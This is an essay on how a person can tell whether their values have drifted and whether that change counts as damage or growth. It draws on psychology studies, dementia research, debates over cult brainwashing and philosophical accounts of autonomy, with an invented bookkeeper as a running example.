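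Chance affects these records as well. Suppose Ruth found that her queries had fallen from eleven in the year before the lifts to two in the year since, out of the same number of claims. If each query were an independent event and her habits hadn't changed, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 45 times. She would have good reason to think something had changed, though not necessarily her honesty. Choosing in January which records to count would also stop her from picking the flattering ones later.

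### When writing down reasons changes the value

Keeping such a record can affect the values in it, because people may rate a value differently after analysing their reasons for it. Maio and Olson found this when testing the idea that values are *truisms*, beliefs that people widely share but rarely question. Their participants apparently had few reasons ready, and the reasons they came up with on the spot affected their ratings.

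So if Ruth writes a page in January on why honesty matters and then rates its importance, the rating may partly reflect how well the writing went. If her first reasons seem weak, she may rate honesty lower even if Dennis has said nothing to her.

The rating after such an exercise may be more or less accurate than the rating before it. Reflection could help someone find out what she really cares about, but one of Maio and Olson's experiments suggests that it can make ratings less accurate for *high self-monitors*, people who adjust how they present themselves to suit the situation. After they analysed their reasons, their ratings predicted their attitudes on related matters less well than their earlier ratings did. The analysis did not have this effect on other people, so the result doesn't justify a general rule against reflection.

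Schwartz thought that few people spend time considering what is important to them, and that those who think hard about it may be puzzled or disturbed by their conclusions. That is one reason he designed his questionnaire to ask people how much a described person is like them instead of asking directly how important a value is.

Ruth could limit the problem by doing the ratings first, then the dilemmas, and writing out her reasons last. She could also repeat the exercise a few weeks later, before the lifts begin, and use the second set of answers as her baseline. Any change caused by writing out her reasons would probably have happened by then, so she would be less likely to blame Dennis for it in December.

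### Training people to notice drift

Most people won't keep a set of dated dilemmas, so some researchers want to teach them to notice drift as it happens. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) propose this for people who regularly use AI systems. *Metacognition* means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. They use *cognitive drift* to mean gradual changes in things like a person's beliefs, how confident they need to be, and how they frame a question. The researchers say drift isn't inherently harmful, but they are concerned about drift that nobody observes or manages.

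They suggest simple routines. Before a conversation, users decide whether they want the AI as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner. If a reply seems unusually smooth and persuasive, they ask for the strongest counterargument. Every week or so, they look back for signs that their questions have narrowed or their confidence has grown. If they keep rephrasing the same question, they stop or ask something broader. Before acting on an important judgment, they wait and check an independent source.

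Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present a framework and a research agenda but haven't yet tested whether the training works. Their examples also concern beliefs and standards of evidence more than values. A counterargument can expose a weak factual claim, but if Ruth's priorities have shifted, she will weigh it using her new priorities.

The delay looks like the most useful routine for values, because it can work even if nobody notices that their values have changed. If a conversation shifts Ruth's priorities for an hour, waiting until the next day to approve a claim would keep her from acting on the temporary priorities. The delay wouldn't protect her from a change that had built up over a year.

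The weekly review is meant to catch slow changes, but it could easily miss them if users compare each week only with the one before. A drift of 0.1 points a month is about 0.02 points a week, which nobody could notice in a review of the past seven days. The review would work better if users compared themselves with a fixed record. Software that requires a user to draft her own thoughts before the AI responds, which the researchers also suggest, could provide this record. If it saved the drafts with their dates, she could compare this week's with those from a year ago. Saved conversations would help too, since they preserve what each side wrote, whereas Ruth has no transcript of her drives with Dennis.

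A good test of the training would have to include people whose values had stayed the same. If the training led everyone to report more drift, it would have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling whether they had changed.

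## Can other people see a change that the person cannot?

Suppose that at Christmas Ruth complains about a new auditor who queries everything, and her sister says, "You used to be the one who queried everything." Ruth remembers always being fairly relaxed about such things, but her sister remembers a phone call in January in which Ruth said she could never cover for a cheat. The sister has never been in Dennis's car, so a year of his conversation hasn't directly affected her judgment. Psychologists call someone like her an *informant*, a person who knows someone well and reports on them.

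### What friends judge better

In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) argues that people who know someone judge some of her traits better than she does and others worse. Vazire predicts that people will judge themselves best on traits that others can't easily observe, such as anxiety. Others will do better on very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, because people find it hard to be objective about those in themselves.

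*Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010) describes a study by Vazire in which 165 volunteers rated themselves and were rated by their friends and by people they had just met. Vazire compared these ratings with how the volunteers performed on several tasks. They took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a two-minute speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies.

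Vazire summarises the results in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010). People rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, but their friends were more accurate about their intelligence and creativity. Self-ratings and friends' ratings were equally accurate for talkativeness and assertiveness. Friends tended to be flattering, but the people they praised most did score highest on the tests. Vazire writes in *Knowing Others and Being Known* that people's own ratings of traits like intelligence, by contrast, had almost no relationship to reality.

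In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl compared participants' ratings of themselves, and ratings by people close to them, with the participants' daily behaviour. For four days, participants wore a recorder that switched on at intervals. Overall, the two kinds of rating were about equally accurate. Participants knew better how much they argued, while the people close to them knew better how often they went to class. According to W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, the average of two or three acquaintances' ratings is sometimes more accurate than a person's own.

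Values have features of both kinds of trait. Ruth should know best how deeply she cares about honesty, because that is a private feeling. But she badly wants to be honest, so her friends may be better judges of whether she is. Vazire thinks friends probably also know better whether someone is selfish or callous. However, Vazire's laboratory evidence was about intelligence and creativity, and dishonesty is harder for friends to see because people hide it. Ruth's sister, for example, can hear her grumble about an auditor but can't see which claims Ruth signs.

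These studies also compared different people at a single point in time. A friend might know that Ruth is more honest than Dennis without noticing that she is less honest than she was a year ago.

### Why telling people one's values may not help

Ruth could try to help her sister by explaining what matters to her, but she would probably overestimate how much this revealed. In the first experiment in *Value Revelations* (Pronin, Fleming and Steffel, 2008), 36 Princeton students each recorded a list of about five things that were important to them, and each recording went to another student. Both students rated how much the list revealed about the speaker on a seven-point scale. Speakers gave their own lists an average of 4.19, while listeners gave them 3.57. Listeners also gave an average of 3.57 to recordings in which speakers spent 30 seconds saying whatever came into their heads.

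In a second experiment, students wrote essays about why their families were important to them. Writers and readers agreed about how clearly the essays conveyed this, but the writers thought the essays revealed more about them than the readers did. The writers also thought family mattered more to them than to the average person, and readers were less convinced. Pronin and colleagues explain that people feel how strongly they hold their own values, while others hear only a commonplace statement.

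The experiments measured listeners' impressions, so they don't show how much the listeners had learned. But those impressions were reasonable. Ruth would have said in both January and December that honesty mattered to her, so her sister would learn more by asking whether Ruth would sign a false claim for a friend.

### An outdated picture of oneself

Frontotemporal dementia provides some of the clearest cases in which relatives see a change that the person does not. The disease damages the front of the brain and can change a person's behaviour and character before it noticeably affects memory. In *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005) studied 12 people with this disease, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older adults. Participants described their current personality on a questionnaire. A close relative completed it twice,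 once about the person now and once about the person before the illness.

The table shows how far the self-ratings of people with frontotemporal dementia differed from each of their relatives' ratings. Ten points is one standard deviation in the general population, and a minus sign means patients rated themselves lower on the trait than their relatives did.

| Trait | Difference from relatives' current rating | Difference from relatives' rating of the past |
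|---|---|---|
| Aloof, introverted | −20.7 | 1.3 |
| Unassured, submissive | −15.4 | 1.2 |
| Cold-hearted | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Outgoing | 18.8 | −2.6 |

On six of the eight traits, patients' descriptions of themselves matched their relatives' accounts of the past better than the relatives' accounts of the present. On the other two, they matched both about equally well. Rankin and colleagues conclude that the patients had stopped updating their picture of themselves after they fell ill. People with Alzheimer's disease also gave outdated accounts of some traits, including how outgoing they were, but overall their self-ratings were about as accurate as those of healthy people.

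This error is the reverse of recall bias, because the patients made the present look like the past, but both errors lead people to underestimate how much they have changed.

Part of the result may have a less striking explanation. The patients' earlier personalities were more attractive than their current ones, so patients who simply described themselves favourably would have come closer to the description of their earlier personality. The relatives were also relying on memory, and may have remembered the patients as warmer than they had been. Rankin and colleagues treated the relatives' ratings as the standard of accuracy, so the study can't show how large these errors were.

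Even so, other researchers have found a gap too wide for mild nostalgia to explain. In *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, 15 patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia and their informants rated how much the patients had changed. For apathy, the median change was 1 point according to the patients and 38 according to the informants. For loss of inhibition, the medians were 0 and 19, respectively.

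Relatives can be slow to notice too. The family in *Behind closed doors* later concluded that the father's symptoms had probably begun about eight years before his diagnosis, but the early changes were too subtle and gradual for them to say exactly when. People who see someone every day may compare him with how he was last week, and so miss a slow change just as he does. An old friend who visits once a year might notice it sooner.

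### Which changes make someone seem like a stranger

Relatives seem to care especially about changes in moral character. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses of patients, through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and 15 others, such as curiosity and humour. They also said how much the patient still seemed like the same person.

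Patients with ALS averaged 4.22 on a scale from 1 to 5 for being "the same person underneath", compared with 3.37 for those with Alzheimer's disease and 2.99 for those with frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so general disability doesn't explain the difference.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted a perceived loss of identity, holding the others constant. A rise of one standard deviation in moral change went with a rise of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived loss. Difficulty with language had a small effect (0.15), memory loss had practically none (−0.03), and the researchers detected no effect from changes in the non-moral traits.

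The result for memory is less certain among the Alzheimer's patients alone, where a broader measure of memory loss had an estimated effect of 0.28, compared with 0.52 for moral change. The memory estimate could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Also, the same relative rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a relative who was hurt or exhausted might have judged both harshly.

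A person can also seem like someone else after changing for the better. Strohminger recalled a woman who had not been very nice but became "really, really nice" after a disease took hold, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Would You Rather Lose Your Morals or Your Memory?*. In The New Republic, she said that the woman "didn't seem like the same person". If Ruth's sister says that Ruth isn't herself, she may have noticed a real moral change, but not necessarily a bad one.

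### When patients report more than their relatives

The evidence from Parkinson's disease is more mixed. Some people who take dopamine agonists, a class of drugs used to treat it, develop compulsions such as gambling, shopping or a preoccupation with sex. For *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Baumann-Vogel, Valko and colleagues, 2015), 150 patients and 64 caregivers completed questionnaires about these problems. Caregivers reported excessive sexual preoccupation in 55% of cases, while patients reported it in 17%. For *punding*, which is pointless repetitive activity such as sorting objects for hours, the figures were 22% and 9%. The researchers concluded that patients underestimate some of their compulsions.

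A newer study, *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026), compared the answers of 42 patients and their caregivers and did not find this pattern. On the main questionnaire, 20 patients gave themselves a higher total score than their caregivers did, 17 gave a lower one and 5 gave the same. Three patients reported enough sexual preoccupation to suggest a disorder, but their caregivers' answers did not suggest one.

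Patients' mean total was 8.7 and caregivers' was 8.4, but there were large disagreements within pairs. The researchers estimated that the difference within a pair would usually fall between about −19 and 20 points. Staubo and colleagues therefore warn that one report can't replace the other. They suggest that patients with the worst problems may hide them out of shame or fear of losing their medication. Their patients had been ill for less time than those in the earlier study, which may partly explain the different results.

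*Patient versus informant reporting of ICD symptoms in Parkinson's disease* (Papay, Mamikonyan and colleagues, 2011) used a diagnostic interview to check independently who was right, which neither of the previous comparisons did. In 71 pairs of patients and informants, each group's questionnaires identified everyone the interviewers diagnosed with a compulsion, but also wrongly flagged a quarter of the people without one. Patients and informants agreed only moderately, so they must often have wrongly flagged different people.

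McKinlay (2008) suggests that the two reports differ because caregivers describe what they see, while patients describe what they experience, which they may not have shown or mentioned to anyone. A man could spend every evening fighting an urge to gamble, and his wife would see only that he was quiet. If he hates the urge, his values may not have changed.

### Why illness is an imperfect model of persuasion

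People with frontotemporal dementia can change profoundly, in ways obvious to others, and still describe themselves much as they were. This doesn't show that persuasion has the same effect, because the disease may damage the parts of the brain that people use to monitor themselves, while Dennis's remarks left Ruth's brain healthy. The healthy adults in Rankin and colleagues' study described themselves accurately, but they had hardly changed, so we can't tell whether they would have noticed a large change.

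Relatives of a patient also have a diagnosis, so they have an explanation for the change and know what to look for. A persuaded person has reasons for her new view, and some of them may be good. If Ruth's sister points out that Ruth has become relaxed about receipts, Ruth can reply that she used to humiliate junior staff over trivial sums. Her sister then has to decide whether Ruth's judgment has become worse or better.

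### When families thought a religion had taken over

Many parents faced this problem in the 1970s, when their adult children joined new religious movements such as the Unification Church. A son might leave university, give away his savings and speak of little but the group's teachings. Some parents concluded that the group had brainwashed him and hired "deprogrammers", who sometimes held converts against their will and argued with them until they gave up their new beliefs.

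In 1977, a California judge gave parents temporary legal custody of five adult members of the Unification Church, but an appeals court overturned the decision in *Katz v. Superior Court*. The appeals court asked how a judge could decide whether faith or coercion had changed a person's way of life without also judging the faith itself. Parents could see that a son had changed his life, but they couldn't tell from this whether he had been manipulated.

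The sociologist Eileen Barker rejected the brainwashing explanation in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She tracked more than 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% didn't join, and most of those who did had left within two years. If the workshops could overpower anyone's will, far more people should have joined and stayed.

Barker's recruitment figures are strong evidence against an irresistible technique, but weaker evidence that the group treated its converts fairly, since recruitment can be fraudulent even if it fools only one person in ten. The psychologist Margaret Singer argued that such groups did use systematic manipulation. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to accept a report on the subject by a task force she led, saying it lacked scientific rigour. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki later defended a narrower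 idea of brainwashing, as a process that makes committed members feel unable to leave. Barker's figures don't show whether that happens.

Former members' accounts depend partly on how they left. Stuart Wright (1984) interviewed 45 people who had left three of these movements voluntarily. About two-thirds felt wiser for the experience, and only 9% said the group had duped or brainwashed them. James Lewis (1986) found that people who had been through deprogramming were much more likely to describe their experience as brainwashing. They may have had worse experiences, or they may have learned the explanation from their deprogrammers. If a convert's parents, his deprogrammer and eventually the convert all say he was brainwashed, they could all be repeating one person's theory.

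Families also have their own interests. Parents may want a son to come home, marry within their faith or take over the business. Ruth's husband might dislike Dennis and be glad of a reason to end the lifts. Informants with such motives can still be right, but they would be inclined to report damage even if there were none.

### When agreement is evidence

Other people can miss a change because the same influence has reached them. A Bennington graduate's liberal husband would have had little reason to find her politics strange. If Dennis drove Ruth's husband to work too, her husband might also think the receipts were petty.

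Friends may also rely on what a person tells them about herself. In *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, informants' ratings correlated with people's own ratings at 0.63 to 0.72 for four of five broad personality traits, but with other informants' ratings at only 0.29 to 0.35. One possible reason is that each friend had accepted much of the person's own account. If so, a friend who assures Ruth that she is as honest as ever may only be repeating what Ruth has said about herself.

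The value of agreement among informants depends on how they reached their opinions. As an invented example, suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that she has become much less honest. A friend would say so 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. One such remark is three times as likely if Ruth has changed, so it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

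If three people reach the same view independently, the odds triple three times, to 27 to 9, and the probability is 75%. If Ruth's sister had the idea and the other two took her word for it, their remarks add no evidence and the probability stays at 25%.

Ruth would do best to ask people who see different parts of her life, such as her sister, a colleague who handles expense claims and an old friend who has never met Dennis. She should ask them before they have discussed it with each other, and ask what she has done or said rather than whether she has changed. Their answers would be more convincing if they described different incidents that suggested the same change. Even then, they would be better evidence that her priorities had shifted than that Dennis had manipulated her.

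Silence is harder to interpret. With the same figures, a friend would say nothing 40% of the time if Ruth had changed and 80% of the time if she hadn't, so each friend's silence, if independent of the others', would halve the odds that she had changed. But if friends were so polite that they mentioned a real change only 25% of the time, they would say nothing 75% of the time if she had changed and 80% if she hadn't, and she could learn almost nothing from their silence.

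## Which changes count as damage, and can a person decide that in advance?

Suppose Ruth's dated dilemmas, her expense records and her sister all suggest that she now puts loyalty before honesty, and she accepts this. She still has to decide whether the change has damaged her values or improved them.

Ruth could have reached this ranking in different ways. Suppose that at thirty she was proud of her strictness and reported a junior clerk over a £30 taxi fare, and the firm dismissed him. Her sister thought this was cruel and argued with her about it, on and off, for ten years. Ruth eventually met the clerk, heard what losing the job had done to his family, and concluded that she had been hiding behind the rules. Most people would call this growth, but they would call it manipulation if Ruth had never met the clerk and Dennis had changed her ranking over two years with guilt and made-up stories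 of betrayal.

Philosophers have proposed several tests that might separate the two cases. Most were designed to settle whether a person is autonomous, meaning self-governing, or morally responsible for her actions, so they need some adapting before they can be applied to damage.

### Does she stand behind the value now?

Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's desires from their attitudes to those desires. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) recounts his example of two drug addicts, one who rejects his craving and one who approves of it. On Frankfurt's view, the craving belongs to the willing addict in a way it doesn't to the unwilling one. Applied to values, the test is whether Ruth, when she thinks about it, wholeheartedly wants loyalty to guide her.

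She passes the test in both cases, because skilled manipulation by Dennis would leave her as content with her priorities as ten years of argument with her sister would. She would fail only if he manipulated her so clumsily that she felt uneasy about what she had become.

Frankfurt accepted this consequence for moral responsibility. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as writing that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and the desire fits the rest of his psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way". That may be right about blame. If Ruth signs a false claim and is glad she did, her employer can hold her responsible no matter who taught her to think that way. But the employer could also believe that Dennis had damaged her values.

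Asking Ruth to reflect harder doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that a manipulated person's judgments about her desires may be as distorted as the desires themselves. If those judgments need approval from a further judgment, that one needs approval too, and the series never ends.

The test can also rule out growth. Halfway through the years of argument, Ruth would have been torn between her old strictness and her sister's view of it. Callard describes people in this state as neither identifying with the new outlook nor feeling alienated from it. If wholehearted approval were necessary, Ruth's new concern for the clerk would not have counted as hers until she had fully acquired it.

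### Would her earlier self have accepted it?

One test counts a change in values as damage if the person's earlier self would not have approved of it. This test catches Dennis's manipulation of Ruth, which would have appalled her at thirty. But she would have been just as appalled to hear that she would one day put a friend before the rules because of a dismissed clerk, so the test rules out that change too. It would also rule out most learning about what matters.

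The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that the earlier self is a good judge. In *Becoming a Vampire*, she imagines a person who can become a vampire forever with one painless bite. The person's friends have all done it, and they say they would never go back but that a human can't understand what it is like. Paul argues that the person can't choose by comparing the two lives, because she has no idea what life as a vampire would be like. Her friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter either, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

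Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something she could learn in no other way and also changes her core preferences. Her main real-life example is becoming a parent. Critics think she exaggerates how little a person can know about such an experience beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's reply that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Other critics imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw, and argue that it would be reasonable to look.

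The box shows that a person can sometimes predict she will be glad of an experience without knowing what it is like, but not that her gladness would be a sign of better values. If everyone who rode to work with Dennis said afterwards that he had opened their eyes, he could be either wise or a skilled manipulator.

Callard offers a different account of how people can acquire new values. She first argues that they can't do it by consulting their existing values. If Ruth asks whether honesty is worth valuing, she will judge it as someone who already values honesty. She could ask whether a person who cared only about fairness and independence should value honesty too, but she is not that person. Or she might find that her values would fit together better if loyalty ranked higher, but concluding that she ought to care more about loyalty is different from caring more about it.

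Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson to explain the difficulty. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, she didn't bring the change about herself. Callard's solution is *aspiration*, in which someone tries to become a person who sees a value she can now only glimpse. She has to judge her progress by the standards of that later self. For example, a beginner who wants to appreciate wine doesn't yet know what she is trying to taste, so she relies on the standards of the connoisseur she hopes to become.

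This fits the growth case well. Ruth might have suspected from her sister's arguments that she was missing something, and gone to see the clerk without knowing what she would learn. But after two years with Dennis, she would also think her earlier self had missed something. Callard therefore needs her further condition, that the change must be the person's own work. Parents, teachers and lovers can help a person with that work but can't do it for her.

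However, a manipulator can use a person's own effort. Someone who joins a deceptive religious group may study and struggle with doubt for years, and Ruth might try hard to become the good friend that Dennis described. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, also objects that Callard's aspirants have one reason unrelated to the new value and another that they can't yet grasp. If Ruth visited the clerk only to end the quarrel with her sister, it is hard to say that the value she later acquired guided her there.

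### How did the value arise?

Alfred Mele's best-known example, from 1995, concerns two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because her own reflection has led her to value philosophy above everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he hires brainwashers who study Ann and then give Beth the same values without her knowledge. Beth wakes up eager to work, and when she reflects on her new priorities, she endorses them.

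Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls people in such pairs "psychological twins". He argues that since they now have the same relevant psychology, only their histories can explain why one of them governs herself and the other doesn't. The brainwashers can leave Beth's ability to reflect intact. If they make the new values central to her identity, she will usually judge the rest of her life by those values and seldom question them.

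John Christman proposed a test of whether a desire is autonomous, based on how the desire developed. Mele (1993) quotes the original version in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception.

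People can object to how they acquired something and still be glad to have it. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, describes someone who loves playing the piano but hates the way he was taught. Christman's later account, which Quante (2013) sets out in full in *Autonomous by Default*, depends on the person's attitude to the value itself once she knows its history. She has to imagine reflecting on it repeatedly, under varied conditions and without distortion. The value counts as hers if she would not then feel *alienated* from it. Being alienated from a value means being unable to keep it as part of an acceptable story of one's life.

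In the growth case, Ruth's change passes the test because she already knows about the arguments and the clerk and doesn't want to disown what she learned. In the manipulation case, suppose Dennis's wife shows Ruth messages in which he boasts of inventing the stories. Ruth may feel sick and reject the priorities he gave her, in which case the change correctly fails the test. But she may instead say that although he shouldn't have lied, he did help her see what friends are for.

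### A judge who may have been altered

If Ruth forgives Dennis, we can't tell whether she has judged the change fairly or the change has made her forgiving, because loyalty would lead her to excuse a friend's lies. More generally, Weimer points out that a person's response in Christman's imagined reflection depends on her present mind. Christman's test therefore has trouble with the kind of case that defeated Frankfurt's.

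Christman's requirement of undistorted reflection is meant to deal with this. If it excludes only distortions such as exhaustion, drugs and fear, Ruth can meet it while reasoning calmly from the priorities Dennis gave her. If those priorities also count as distortions, the test works, but only because someone has already decided they are illegitimate.

Requiring a person to reflect under a variety of conditions is more useful. Ruth could think about the messages at home, on holiday, and after a month without seeing Dennis. If she excuses him only on days when he has driven her to work, the favour is probably affecting her judgment. But a change that had become stable would survive all of these occasions, so this test would not detect it.

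Someone else could also reflect on Ruth's behalf, since Quante notes that Christman's test allows an onlooker to work out how a person would respond. But the onlooker has to decide which values to attribute to her. Using her present values brings the problem back, and using her values from before the lifts returns to the test that blocked growth. Christman admits that imagined reflection is a shaky standard, because accidental factors could affect its outcome. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he also considers the objection that such tests demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

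Quante thinks accounts of autonomy should treat people's values as their own by default, unless there are grounds to challenge them. This doesn't settle what Ruth should conclude about Dennis, but it makes her task manageable because she doesn't have to prove that every value she holds was formed without improper influence. She does have a specific reason to examine her loyalty, since she now knows that some of the stories it was based on were false.

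Mele's approach is to leave the person's reaction out. On the account that Weimer describes, a value is not authentically a person's own if the process that produced it bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as assessing and revising her principles, and left her practically unable to get rid of it. Mele's 2025 paper states a narrower condition about responsibility. A person is not responsible for an act if:

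1. for years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing;
2. she was responsible for having those values;
3. recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent, suddenly and radically transformed them;
4. the new values left her unable to choose otherwise, or any ability to do so came only from values that the manipulation had produced.

An exceptionally kind person who wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer would meet these conditions. Ruth would not, because Dennis took two years and worked partly through her own reasoning, by giving her false information. But Mele presents the conditions as sufficient to excuse someone, so a change that doesn't meet them can still be illegitimate.

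If bypassing were enough to make a change damage, too many changes would count. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* observes that everyday influences may often affect people's attitudes this way. Ruth could grow fond of a song, a town or a colleague through familiarity without anyone having wronged her. Damage also doesn't require a bad intention. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses cases in which the same change results from a force that isn't an agent, and a head injury can alter someone's values without anyone intending it.

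A value's history alone can't settle whether a change counts as damage, because a value with a good origin can later become one that its owner can't give up. Mele imagines an addiction specialist, Alice, who deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin for research. When she decides the experiment is too dangerous, she can't get rid of the desire for heroin, so she no longer has it freely even though she acquired it freely.

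Tests of history still have a practical advantage, because other people can investigate whether Dennis invented the stories, hid his purpose, or discouraged Ruth from talking to her sister, and the answers don't depend on how Ruth now feels about him. But people have to use their own values to decide which of those facts make an influence illegitimate.

### Sour grapes and good reasons

People can also lose a value because their circumstances made it hard to act on. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences that adjust this way *adaptive preferences*. The adjustment happens without the person's awareness, unlike a deliberate effort to want only what she can have.

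Suppose Ruth's director approves every claim she rejects. After a year of pointless arguments, she decides that strictness is petty. Nobody set out to change her values, and she may be happier. Elster suggested that adaptation, unlike learning, is reversible. If a new director backed her decisions and she soon became strict again, she had probably just adapted to the old director. If she had changed her mind because of what she learned from the clerk, a supportive director wouldn't change it back.

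This is one of the few tests someone could carry out, but it is imperfect. A change that began as adaptation can become permanent, and some adaptation is wise. An injured runner who comes to love chess would not obviously be better off longing for the track. The test is also little help in judging Dennis's influence, because he used persuasion and took no options away.

Another approach is to check whether a person can respond to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes accounts on which people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what they do. Ruth's sister could apply this test to Ruth, who had always cited Dennis's stories as her reason for valuing loyalty. If Ruth learns that the stories were false and gives loyalty no less weight, something else is sustaining that priority.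 In the growth case, if Ruth learned that the clerk had in fact stolen £20,000 and then revised her view of his dismissal, that would suggest her new priorities were still open to evidence.

People whose values are intact can also be hard to persuade. An honest bookkeeper may be unmoved by a hundred clever arguments for fraud. To judge whether the bookkeeper's values are intact, her sister would have to decide which reasons ought to persuade her, and a manipulated person and her critics are likely to disagree about that.

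One can also judge a value by its content. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes theories on which holding values that are morally flawed, or clearly bad for the person, can indicate a lack of autonomy. Someone who thinks no good reasoning could lead a bookkeeper to cover for fraud will be drawn to this test, and will doubt that Ruth's change was growth even after she met the clerk. But people who use the test must first agree on which values are flawed. A dishonest bookkeeper whom someone had brainwashed into honesty would also pass it.

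### Binding a later self

A person who has changed may be a poor judge of the change, so they might try to decide beforehand what would count as damage. Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

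Years later, the middle-aged nobleman asks her to revoke the document. She may feel that only the young man she made her promise to could release her from it. Her husband could answer that he is the person she promised, that he has learned how estates work, and that a boy of twenty had no right to dispose of his land. The young man's claim that he would cease to exist doesn't settle this, because the older man could say just as sincerely that the young socialist was never his true self. Keeping the promise would let the young man's wishes prevail without showing that he was right.

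Dementia can raise the same question even when no one has made a promise. Someone may write instructions about her medical care and later, when she is ill, seem to want something different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the illness has really made her a different person, following the earlier instructions resembles binding one person to another's preferences.

Advance decisions are easier to defend when the change is temporary. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. He plugs their ears with wax so the song can't change their minds, and they untie him once the ship has passed.

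Psychiatrists call a similar arrangement a *Ulysses contract*. While she is well, a person with bipolar disorder might write that if she sleeps less than three hours a night for several nights and starts giving away her savings, doctors should treat her even if she refuses. Tania Gergel and colleagues reported in 2021 on the written comments of 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain. About four in five favoured such directives, mostly because they knew that illness distorted their thinking.

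Patients who make these contracts have advantages that Ruth lacks. They have often been ill before, so they can describe the warning signs from experience. Doctors can look for those signs without deciding how people should live. Most importantly, patients usually recover and can then say whether the treatment was right. Their judgment is imperfect evidence, since a patient might approve partly because everyone around her does. But Ruth may never return to her old priorities, and if she does, it may be because someone else has persuaded her.

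### Gandhi and the pills

Gradual change in a person's values is harder to guard against, because the person may have good reason to accept each small step. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines that Gandhi, a pacifist, would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into a murderer, but accepts a million to take one that reduces his reluctance to kill by only 1%. He would still be one of the most peaceful people alive, and he could give the money to charity. After each pill, he gets the same offer again.

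Suppose Gandhi is always comfortable with becoming 5 percentage points less reluctant than he is at the time, but no more. The table shows his reluctance as a percentage of its starting level.

| Reluctance of the Gandhi who decides | Lowest level he accepts | Pills taken by then | Money received by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 5 | $5 million |
| 95% | 90% | 10 | $10 million |
| 90% | 85% | 15 | $15 million |
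| 50% | 45% | 55 | $55 million |
| 5% | 0% | 100 | $100 million |

The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills. But when he decides whether to take the sixth, he has only 95% of his original reluctance to murder, thinks of his original self as a "stuck-up goody-goody", and is comfortable with dropping to 90%. He approves of each decision when he makes it, yet the original Gandhi would have rejected every level below 95%.

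If the original Gandhi foresees all this, he has three options. He can refuse every pill and stay at 100% with no money. He can take the first pill without a way to stop and end up at 0% with $100 million. Or he can find a way to stop at 95% with $5 million, which is the outcome he prefers. If he can't make himself stop there, he should refuse the first pill, even though that pill alone would do almost no harm.

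Alexander suggests a *Schelling fence*, a dividing line that Gandhi commits in advance to defend. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. This may work, since the pills reduce his reluctance to kill but needn't affect his respect for oaths. For more security, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth.

The size and kind of penalty matter. At 95%, Gandhi can earn another $5 million by going down to 90%. He will sacrifice possessions worth $3 million to him for that money, but will stop at 95% if they are worth $8 million. He must also still value them after five pills, so a library of books on non-violence would be a poor choice, and the friend must not be taking the pills too.

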